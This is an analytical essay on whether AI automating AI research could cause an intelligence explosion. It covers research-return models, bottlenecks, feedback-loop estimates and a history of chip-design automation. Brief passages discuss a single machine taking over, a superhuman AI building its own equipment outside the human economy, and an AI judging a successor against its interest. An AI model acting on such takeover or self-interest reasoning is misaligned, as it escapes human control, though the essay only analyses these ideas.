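MIRI proposed a thought experiment about speed in which AI researchers' brains run 1,000 times faster than normal. The researchers have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. Progress in AI might then be only 50 times as fast, which would still be an enormous change, because they would have to wait for their programs to run and would choose smaller experiments to save time.

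The figure of 50 is a guess, and the actual gain depends heavily on the share of the work that nobody can speed up. If everything else ran 1,000 times faster, a fiftyfold gain would require that share to be only about 2 per cent of the original time. At 20 per cent, the gain would be about fivefold. The share is likely to be smallest in software, where a designer can test a program on the computer it will run on. It is larger for chips, which someone has to manufacture, and larger still for drugs, which doctors have to try on patients.

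### Copying researchers

Machine researchers could multiply much faster than people even if they thought no faster, since a company would need only more computers to run more copies. Chalmers calls this a population explosion and credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff with discussing it in 1985.

A copy would also start with everything the original had learned. MIRI contrasted this with humans, who have to start from nothing in every generation.

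This argument can work without the proportionality thesis. Chalmers asked readers to imagine a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if it were only a very large number of fast minds, none much cleverer than a person. Machines might therefore transform technology even if intelligence had nearly reached its limit.

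It is much less clear how much each extra copy would add. In the exchange collected by Finney and colleagues, Hanson doubted that doubling the number of computer researchers would halve the time computers take to double in speed. He also doubted that crowds of people working on computers in 1700 would have achieved much. They would have lacked the materials, mathematics and other inventions that a computer needs.

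MIRI cited a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who planned their moves together on an internet forum, led by four chess masters. It used the game to show that human minds combine badly because speech is a slow way to exchange thoughts, and suggested that machines would do better. But the game also suggests that we can't simply multiply one machine researcher's output by the number of copies, because the copies may think so alike that they make the same mistakes.

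Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what kind of discovery drives progress. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a few big breakthroughs, after which an AI could improve itself rapidly. Hanson thought the history of AI showed the value of "lots of little insights", which take people years of study and experience to build up. If Hanson was right, no single idea will put one machine far ahead of the others, and improvements will come from many laboratories and firms that keep learning from one another.

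Another participant, John Clark, asked what would happen if the little insights started to arrive astronomically faster. He also pointed out that people can pass on what they learn but not improvements to their brains, whereas an AI could pass on both. Hanson agreed that this would make change faster, all else being equal, but wanted to know how much faster and whether all else would be equal.

Hanson's view is a good argument against a sudden takeover by one machine, but not a strong one against a break in the rate of change, because a very large number of small improvements, made quickly by many firms, would also be a break. He has considered how fast the economy might grow after another change as large as the industrial revolution.

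### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet objected to the idea that a mind could become ever more intelligent through changes to itself alone. He argued that human intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up without human company do not learn to speak or think as others do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and would have solved only the problems that came up in that life. He compared improving a brain in isolation to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which does not by itself increase output.

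On this view, the designer of AI is civilisation as a whole, including its books, computers and institutions. Civilisation has been improving its own ability to solve problems for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Damien Sullivan had made a similar point in the 1998 discussion. He said that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, so the companies that build such things are already superhuman designers. He thought better links between minds would make these companies more efficient but would not make design a different kind of process.

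MIRI answered that the same argument would imply that humans couldn't have become far more capable than chimpanzees, which also depend on their surroundings. It added that the achievements of the cleverest people don't show what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design. Its favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries.

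The example shows that a machine can sometimes do without an inherited culture. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can work out who has won without any tests outside the computer. A biologist needs such tests to find out whether a molecule is poisonous. AI research lies somewhere between the two, since a program can score many of its own experiments, but large experiments are slow and expensive.

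Some commentators stressed the importance of bodies and culture to intelligence. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs them, engineers can provide them, for example by giving an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems. Systems trained on a large part of what people have written already have much of human culture. This answers the claim that an isolated mind cannot be very intelligent, but not Chollet's claim about bottlenecks, because a mind that needs a rich environment may also have to wait for it.

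The two sides also disagreed about the pace of past progress. Chollet thought that scientific progress had been roughly linear, and that physics had advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, despite far more research in the later period. MIRI broadly accepted this for recent decades but blamed human bureaucracy, which it did not expect to affect a single machine. It gave no evidence for that explanation, and Thorstad's figures suggest another, that the remaining discoveries are harder. MIRI also cited the growth of the world economy as a clear example of nonlinear progress. The two sides had no agreed way to measure scientific progress, so they could judge the same century differently.

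### Designs that people could not have foreseen

MIRI illustrated the argument about foresight with an air conditioner. Someone in 1517 who saw the plans for one would not have recognised them as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. A machine much cleverer than people might produce designs equally puzzling to us.

A weakness of the example is that people in 1517 had the same kind of brain as people today, and a patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner to them. They lacked knowledge, which people have since acquired without superhuman help. Ordinary progress can therefore also produce things that earlier generations could not have predicted. Vinge needs the stronger claim that some designs would remain beyond human understanding even after an explanation.

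In the 1998 debate, Vinge defended only his milder claim, that progress would be harder to understand than before, and Hanson found little to object to in it. Another participant, Michael Lorrey, compared the singularity to a horizon that people will never reach, because they can see further ahead as they become more capable. Vinge agreed that it might look that way to someone whose own mind was growing. He still preferred the word "singularity", because "horizon" suggests a change that ordinary human flexibility could cope with, and he expected a change more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

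If machines only compressed 500 years of ordinary progress into five, people would find the result as hard to predict as people in 1517 would have found 2017, but they would have much less time to catch up. The loss of foresight would then be a consequence of speed. It would be a separate cause of the break only if Vinge's stronger claim were true.

People can also judge a design they could not have predicted. Someone from 1517 could have stood in front of the air conditioner and felt the cold air. But such tests take time. A company that insisted on understanding or testing every design before the next one began would keep some control but lose much of the speed that makes machine-led design attractive.

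### From the laboratory to everyone else

Even if machines invented things much faster, people would still have to put the inventions to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. They compare it to electricity. Factories gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rearranged whole factories to suit electric power.

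Hanson had said much the same to Finney in 1998. Finney expected laboratories to produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, which might divide the people who rushed ahead from those who held back. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could use, and that "the rate at which changes can be absorbed has long been a limiting factor". In the kitchen example, a program that finishes the design in a second instead of a night does not speed up delivery of the cupboards.

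MIRI replied to this kind of objection that a sufficiently capable machine could bypass the existing economy. For example, it might learn to design proteins with any function it needed and use them to build its own equipment. If that were possible, the habits of human organisations would matter much less. But this reply assumes that the machine is already superhuman, so it cannot explain how machines would become superhuman while they still depended on human suppliers.

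Slow adoption of new technology is a stronger objection to a sudden transformation of society than to a sudden acceleration in AI. When an AI company's programs find a better way to train AI systems, the company can use it at once, without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. Slow adoption elsewhere could still reduce the money available for the next generation of systems, and new chips still have to come from factories. But machine-led design could speed up sharply inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changed at its usual pace.

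### Which disagreements can measurement settle?

Much of this dispute is about quantities that researchers could measure, at least for the AI systems they already have.

| Disagreement | A measurement that would help |
|---|---|
| Whether better machine designers produce proportionately better successors | The gain in each generation, when the previous generation did the design |
| Whether research effort can outrun the growing difficulty of discoveries | The effort needed for each equal improvement |
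| How far bottlenecks limit faster thinking | The share of a project's time spent waiting for experiments, equipment or people |
| How much extra copies add | Results from small and large groups of copies working on the same problem |
| Whether progress comes from big wins or little insights | The share of all improvement due to the few largest advances |
| Whether people can follow machine designs | How often engineers correctly predict which designs will work |
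| How fast inventions spread | The time between a tool's release and its routine use |

These measurements would still not show how gains change over a long chain of machines. Thorstad objected that Chalmers had drawn a conclusion about such a chain from one point near its beginning. The same objection would apply to anyone who measured a proportionate or shrinking gain between two of today's systems and assumed that the pattern would continue far beyond human ability.

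Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, and none of the measurements would bear on that directly. People might decide not to build such machines or prevent others from building them, and a machine might see that a more capable successor was not in its interest. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build the machines first.

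## Would the process run away, settle or slow down?

Once machines do AI research, each improvement to them increases the research effort, because better machines get more work done. Progress keeps accelerating only if this effort grows faster than discoveries get harder to make. Otherwise progress slows down, though sometimes only after a large initial jump.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

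The simplest account of a runaway goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), and Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doubling times has the same form. In both, machines of human ability improve the computers they run on, so each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. The first doubling takes two years, so infinitely many fit into four years. Solomonoff was much less exact about when this might begin, expecting self-improving AI at some point between 1991 and 2045.

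According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Moravec later found that infinitely many generations of machines can fit into a finite time even if their speed doesn't double each time. Suppose the first generation takes a year to design its successor, the second is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the tenth 100 times. Infinitely many generations then take about 20 months in total. But if the second is only twice as fast as the first, the third 3 times and the tenth 10 times, the total time has no limit. A hundred generations take about five years and a million take about fourteen.

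Solomonoff's version assumes that every doubling of speed needs the same amount of research, while Moravec's assumes only that every generation of computers does. Both assume that faster computers speed up all the work, including building the next computers, and that no physical limit interferes. When Yudkowsky posted his series to the Extropians' email list, Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness and asked for a more detailed argument that the doublings would continue. Another subscriber, Eugene Leitl (1996), thought hardware was "in the saturation zone already", since the speed of computer memory was hardly rising.

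Yudkowsky (1998) later conceded that he had no justification for extending the doublings forever, or for assuming that AI systems would have exactly human abilities. He still considered the series pessimistic in one way, because it included gains in speed but not in intelligence.

The outcome depends on the assumption that every doubling takes equal research. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but the researchers are twice as fast each time, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last and the series ends after eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much research, the two effects cancel and speed doubles every two years forever. If each takes three times as much, the second doubling takes three years and the third takes four and a half, so the process slows down.

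### The standard model

Economists usually describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

d*S*/d*t* = *c* × *L*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

For AI, *S* is software efficiency. If *S* doubles, a developer needs half as much computing to reach a given level of ability. *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make discoveries only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 1, doubling the software's efficiency halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve it.

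When people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. With a fixed staff, each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last. If the staff grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. For example, if λ/β is 0.5 and the staff grows by 10 per cent a year, efficiency eventually grows by 5 per cent a year.

Machine researchers change this because they are software themselves. On a fixed set of computers, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies, so *L* is proportional to *S*. After combining the constants, the percentage growth rate of software becomes:

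growth rate = *c* × *S*^(λ−β)

The outcome now depends on the ratio λ/β, which researchers call the returns to research, or *r*. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as software improves, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is below 1, the growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. In the earlier example, where each doubling took 1.5, 2 or 3 times as much research as the last, *r* was about 1.7, 1 and 0.6.

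The table starts with *S* = 1 and a growth rate of 1 a year in each case.

| Years | λ − β = −0.5 (slows down) | λ − β = 0 (exponential) | λ − β = 0.5 (runs away) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | – |

The threshold matters less in practice than this suggests. If λ − β were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the formula would take 20 years to reach infinity, which is long enough for something else to interrupt the growth.

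Below the threshold, progress could still jump when machines took over. Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so *r* is 0.5, and that the machines supply 100 times as much labour as the people they replace. Growth rises to ten times its old rate, then declines, and by the time it has fallen back to the old rate, software has improved a hundredfold. If the old rate was 1 a year, this improvement takes less than two years, compared with nearly five at the old rate. Everyone would notice the break with earlier change, even though growth had been slowing ever since the machines took over.

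In this model, the machines become more numerous but not more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research on making themselves more intelligent. Yudkowsky called his own series pessimistic for much the same reason.

### How large are the returns to research?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses the hypothesis that AI able to handle the whole cycle of AI development would set off a runaway process. Testing this requires a value for *r*, and estimates based on the data are close to the threshold.

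*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This works if progress has been steady, for the same reason that growth settles at *r* times the rate of hiring. For efficiency, the paper used a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. For effort, it used the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which was two- or threefold a year, and in the supply of AI chips, which was about 3.3-fold. It took both efficiency and effort to be tripling each year, which makes *r* equal to 1.

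Other estimates of efficiency, which they also collected, would give very different answers. The implied values below assume that research effort triples every year.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Initial training, the estimate they used | 3 times | 1.0 |
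| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |

If research effort only doubled every year, each value of *r* would be about 1.6 times as high. The data are therefore compatible with both a process that slows down from the start and one that runs away.

Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of older software which found that a fixed amount of labour produces slower and slower percentage growth, as in farming and semiconductors. According to the 2026 blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. These results are evidence that β is above zero, but a runaway requires only that β be smaller than λ.

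Another reason for doubt is that most of these figures come from years when companies expanded research by hiring people and buying chips. Copies of one program may duplicate each other's work more than people with different training do, which would make λ smaller. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at experiments with many AI agents working in parallel. He found that adding agents helps solve many problems faster, but their ability to solve harder problems often stops improving very quickly. If λ were 0.25, doubling the pace of discovery would take 16 times as many copies, and the process would run away only if β were below 0.25.

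Naam acknowledges that there have been few such experiments. They also tested current systems, and later ones might divide up work much better.

### Can more thinking replace experiments?

The standard model includes only labour, but AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for the final training of its products and most of the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If the hardware stayed fixed, machine researchers would have to share it, however many copies of them there were.

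How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace computing. A researcher with few computers can think harder about which experiment to run, check the code more carefully, or learn more from the results. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 1, a 1 per cent rise in the price of computing relative to labour leads a company to use 1 per cent less computing relative to labour.

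Imagine a laboratory where labour and computing start out equally important. Labour then becomes 1,000 times as plentiful, while computing stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 0 (every task needs both in fixed proportions) | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times |
| Unlimited (either can do the other's job) | 500 times |

When the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. At 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double it, so even a high *r* could not keep the process accelerating. At 1 there is no ceiling, but the threshold for *r* is higher. If labour and computing contribute equally, doubling the labour multiplies research effort by only about 1.4, so *r* has to be above 2. When the elasticity is above 1, labour gradually replaces computing, and the threshold falls back towards 1.

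Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies' use of labour and computing changed with relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to get bigger as AI systems do. Existing computers can run many experiments if researchers can test ideas on small models, but if ideas can only be tested at full size, experiments will need more computing with each new generation of systems.

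AI companies could find out by randomly giving some research teams extra staff and others extra computing. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Computing may also limit how much a discovery helps. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that improvements in algorithms had helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which ability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training computing. If training computing is 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles ability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 leaves ability at 100. In that case, machine researchers would need bigger computers before better algorithms could raise ability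 any further.

Another possible explanation for Gundlach's finding is that companies expected more computing every year, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs. If the supply of computing stopped growing, researchers might look for such algorithms and find them.

### Waiting for the next generation

Smooth equations like the standard model assume that an improvement helps research as soon as somebody makes it. In practice, a company has to finish training a new AI system before that system can work on its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time between a system and its successor the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity.

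Roodman's example of an economy that invests all its output can show why. Each input starts at 1 and grows every generation by the square of its previous amount. If this growth were continuous, each input would reach infinity within a single generation. With separate steps, each input only reaches 2 in that time, and it remains finite after any number of steps.

A process made of steps can reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many steps happen before then. Solomonoff's series meets this condition because each interval is half as long as the one before. If training a new system always takes at least three months, there can be at most four generations a year, and the process can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvement in each generation. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as on Kurzweil's double exponential curve.

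Some steps in the process are much quicker than others. A system might rewrite the program that manages its work in seconds. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. Repeating only the quickest step would probably bring small gains that soon ran out, because the underlying model would stay the same.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore suggests that growth would start at the pace of human research and speed up as machines shortened the time each generation takes. Once that time could shrink no further, growth would settle at a faster exponential rate, then finally slow as the systems approached some limit. For example, if the shortest possible generation took a month and each one improved software efficiency by 20 per cent, efficiency would grow about ninefold a year. Most people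 would consider that explosive, although the curve would have no singularity and its growth rate would have stopped rising.

This also makes an explosion hard to recognise while it is happening. Growth whose monthly rate rises by the same amount each time never reaches infinity, yet if AI ability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, many people would conclude that a singularity was coming. The outcome depends on how growth behaves over the whole period, so nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a short part of it.

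### Paying for more chips

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of computers, but successful AI companies can buy more. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and can do a knowledge worker's job. If it earned $20 or even $200 an hour, companies would have a strong reason to build more chips, and the profits would help pay for them.

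Tom Davidson and colleagues (2026) worked out how to combine such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues use their method, in which the strengths of the loops add together. For example, better software might feed back into software research with a strength of 0.6, while AI revenue pays for more training computing and data with a strength of 0.3 and for more research computing with a strength of 0.2. None of these loops would sustain an acceleration alone, since each is below 1, but together they come to 1.1, which would.

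The loops through the economy are slower, because someone has to earn the money, build the factories and connect the power. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects. AI companies have paid for most of their expansion with investors' money instead of revenue, so their spending depends on what investors expect from AI as well as on what it can already do. If AI does not make the economy grow fast enough, companies may eventually run out of money to spend on it.

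The loops work against each other in one respect. When software efficiency improves faster than chip production, chip shortages become more costly, so companies have more to gain from building factories. But factories take years to build, which is too slow to relieve a shortage that develops within months.

### Manual steps and low ceilings

Research may also contain steps that machines cannot do, and these would limit its speed in the same way as slow experiments. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017) analysed this limit, under which speeding up nine-tenths of a process makes the whole at most ten times as fast. If machines take over 99 per cent of the work, the limit rises to 100 times, and at 99.9 per cent it is 1,000 times. Research can therefore keep speeding up only if machines keep taking over the remaining steps. The last steps may be the hardest to automate. Cunningham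 and colleagues mention research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing.

They expect machines to help much more with some parts of AI development than with others, which could cause what they call growth spurts. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use half of the computing. If machines eliminate almost all the computing one process needs, overall efficiency roughly doubles, but further work on that process will barely help. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. During a spurt, measured growth might accelerate just as it would at the start of a runaway.

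In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. They cite several researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, who think that such agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, an agent may bring fast gains at first and few later. A better agent could find improvements that earlier ones can't, so the pace of progress may depend largely on whether new agents arrive before the old ones run out of improvements they can make.

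Progress also has higher limits. Silicon chips have a best possible design, and neural networks presumably do too. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn facts that nobody knows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that an explosion might stop well short of the highest limit, for example because the systems lack the data they need to learn some skills.

Some quantities could even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in every 1,000, and then none at all. The average time between its mistakes has become infinite, but its success rate has only risen from 99 to 100 per cent. It might be no better than before at any other task.

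Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in work where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making code run faster. The software loop could run on those skills alone. Other abilities and the economy might then improve slowly unless the gains spread.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues asked how strongly each improvement in AI was feeding back into research, without assuming that machines already do all of it. They multiplied three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort that comes from a small gain in AI ability, and the gain in ability that comes from better software. A product above 1 would mean that progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computers.

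They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. On past evidence, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep growth from slowing. So a gain of 4.5 points has to double research effort, or about 15 per cent more effort for each point.

To estimate how much each point had added to productivity, they compared two of Anthropic's AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent required.

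This calculation probably overstates the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, and it describes people's work, not research as a whole. By one estimate, salaries were about a third of the cost of developing leading AI models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity multiplies the total by only 1.6, or about 3 per cent a point.

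But the result also depends on *r*. If software efficiency had grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, and a true fourfold gain in all research effort would have been enough to reach it. The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, so the latest points may have added more than the early ones.

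Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note on its website (METR, 2026), they called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for predicting what will happen. The biggest gap in the data is about how better AI affects research effort, because AI companies have published very little about how they divide their research spending.

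Naam reached a firmer conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). He estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argued that AI research faces diminishing returns at every stage, and would even if machines did all the work. He also cited OpenAI's own records, in which its systems often needed human help with short research tasks. He expected very fast progress by the standards of other technologies, but no sudden explosion without a major new idea.

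The figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected can give nearly the same range. If labour makes up a third of research effort and *r* is 1, a fourfold gain in productivity leaves the loop about 5 times too weak, and a twofold gain leaves it about 11 times too weak. If the fourfold gain applied to all research effort instead, the loop would be too weak by a factor of less than two. So Naam's estimate is reasonable if computing limits research roughly in proportion to its share of the cost, and too pessimistic if machine labour can easily replace computing. Naam said that he might be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data could change his answer.

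*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* sets his case beside METR's November 2026 measurements of progress at Anthropic and an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. In both fields, a system can check many of its answers and practise thousands of times. He expects that once AI matches the best human researchers, each copy will do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it will work faster and never stop.

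Patel and Naam could both be right. In the standard model, a fiftyfold jump in labour, *L*, would raise the growth rate about sevenfold if λ is 0.5 and computing is not the limit, but it would not change *r*. Progress could therefore become several times faster, as Patel expects, and then slow down because the feedback is too weak, as Naam expects.

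## How much design had passed to machines before modern AI?

Computers have helped engineers design computers for decades, and each faster computer could run better design programs. If handing design to machines leads to a break from past trends, the chip industry is a natural place to look for it. By the early 2000s, programs were making most of the detailed choices on a digital chip, but engineers still decided what the chip should do and spent more and more of their time checking that it worked as intended.

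### From drawn lines to written descriptions

Intel's 4004, the first commercial microprocessor, went on sale in 1971 with about 2,300 transistors. Engineers drew its layout by hand, and technicians cut the drawing into sheets of red film, which a camera reduced to the size of the chip. The designers had to understand the factory as well as the circuit, because the factory's equipment determined how close together two lines could run. According to Cadence, which makes chip-design software, this arrangement ended in the late 1970s, when chips became too complex for manufacturing experts to design.

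Carver Mead and Lynn Conway solved the problem with simplified rules that expressed every width and spacing as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda). A line might have to be 2λ wide, for example, and a factory with finer equipment would use a smaller λ. Conway's *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* dates the launch of her chip-design course at MIT to 1978. The engineer Richard Lyon, who built his own simplified rules on λ, advised independent designers of digital chips to avoid needing a factory's detailed data. Designers no longer had to learn how each factory worked, but they still decided where every line went, and machines had not yet taken over any of the design. The rules were a human convention, though simple enough for a program to check.

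Drawing remained slow. *Engines of Progress* (Spencer and Seitz, 1997) compares a designer's screen to a city seen from a skyscraper, with each layer of wiring in its own colour. One such picture covered a square a quarter of a millimetre wide, so a square chip two centimetres wide would fill 6,400 of them.

Placement and routing programs took over much of this drawing. A placement program positions each small circuit, and a routing program connects the circuits with wires. There are too many possible arrangements for any computer to find the best one, so the programs try many, score them by measures such as total wire length, and keep a good one. Engineers stopped positioning individual circuits and wires, but they still chose the outline of the chip, where the largest blocks went, and how much speed to give up to save space or power.

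Logic synthesis, which spread from around 1990, also let engineers stop choosing the circuits. The engineer still decides how fast the chip's clock runs and what the chip does on each tick, such as adding two numbers and storing the sum. A program then selects the logic gates, the small circuits that do this, and rearranges them until the signals arrive in time.

Chip design was still only partly automated in 1997. *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, which the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) produced that year, describes engineers combining synthesis programs with manual methods and "semiautomatic" layout. Engineers passed most performance requirements to one another on paper.

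### Checking becomes the main job

Mistakes in a chip are harder to correct after release than mistakes in software, because the company may have to manufacture the chip again. In 1994 Intel set aside $475 million to replace Pentium processors that made rare errors in division. Engineers therefore test a design in simulation before the factory makes the chip. They once wrote these tests one at a time. Later, programs generated random test inputs within limits that an engineer set, and other programs proved mathematically that a circuit could never break a given rule.

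With these programs, people no longer had to write each test or work through each case, but they still had to say what counted as correct, decide when they had tested enough, and find the cause of each failure. Foster's *Trends in Functional Verification* reports a 2016 industry survey of 1,738 participants that repeated questions from earlier surveys.

| Average chip project | 2007 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
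| Design engineers at the busiest point | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Verification engineers at the busiest point | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Design engineers' own time spent on verification | 46% | 47% |
| Share of project time spent on verification | 46% | 55% |

Verification by design engineers and specialists together made up roughly three-quarters of the engineering work in 2016, up from two-thirds in 2007. Verification engineers spent more time tracking down faults than on any other activity.

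Within a single step such as placement, the program chose what to try, tried it and scored the result, so machines already led that part of the design. People still judged whether the whole chip was right, and more of them did this work as the programs improved.

### The gap that alarmed the industry

The SIA reported in 1997 that the number of transistors on leading chips was growing by 58 per cent a year, while the productivity of processor designers had historically grown by 21 per cent. To keep up, a company would need about 30 per cent more designers every year, or fourteen times as many after a decade. But teams of more than 250 to 300 people were already becoming inefficient and hard to manage. The working group on design agreed that "a crisis is approaching".

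William Spencer, of the industry research consortium SEMATECH, gave similar growth rates of 60 and 20 per cent. Chips then had up to 20 million transistors, and he asked whether anyone would be able to design a processor with 100 million. Four years later, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Design* (ITRS) called the cost of design the "greatest threat to continuation of the semiconductor roadmap".

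Vinge wrote in 1993 that if machine intelligence was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate hardware design. He identified a real danger before these warnings appeared, and his date for it was about right.

ITRS also contains the best evidence of how engineers avoided it. The research firm Gartner/Dataquest estimated how many logic gates one designer could complete in a year and how much each new method had added to that number.

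| Year | New method | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point, with written descriptions | 4,000 |
| 1993 | In-house placement and routing | 5,550 |
| 1995 | Engineers who take a block through every stage | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 |
| 2001 | Tools that work together from description to layout | 91,000 |

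By these estimates, designing a million gates took 250 designers in 1990 and 11 in 2001. A handheld computer chip with 3 million gates cost about $15 million to design in 2001 and would have cost $342 million without the new methods. For a similar product two years later, ITRS's *2003 Edition Design* (2003) estimated $20 million with the new methods and $630 million without them.

The largest gain came from reusing existing blocks, such as processors and memory controllers, in new chips. This multiplied productivity by about six. The other three changes together multiplied it by less than four, and one of those was a change in how people organised their work. Much of the escape from the crisis therefore came from reducing the amount of new design work rather than from passing more of it to machines.

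The estimates are rough. A Japanese industry group put productivity in 1999 at 360,000 new gates per designer, more than six times the Gartner figure. The roadmap's contributors also had a reason to stress the value of design tools, because they were complaining that the industry invested far more in manufacturing. But a sixfold disagreement about the level of productivity does not cast much doubt on its rapid growth.

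### Did automation keep up?

Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, concluded that the industry had never felt the effects of the gap. He recalled the warning as designs growing by 40 per cent a year and productivity by 20, which would have required only about five times as many designers after ten years. His surveys found a smaller increase, from an average peak of about 13 engineers per project in 2007 to 22 in 2016, a rise of 75 per cent. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reported that the 2020 survey found larger designs, shorter schedules and almost unchanged team sizes, and credited both reuse and better tools.

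These averages include many small chips, so they reveal little about the largest projects, the ones that worried SIA. Foster also worked for Mentor Graphics, which sold design tools. In slides from 2017, Foster claimed that design productivity had grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985, but the accompanying graph compares the number of engineers with the number of transistors produced. Making more copies of an existing memory chip raises that measure without any new design work.

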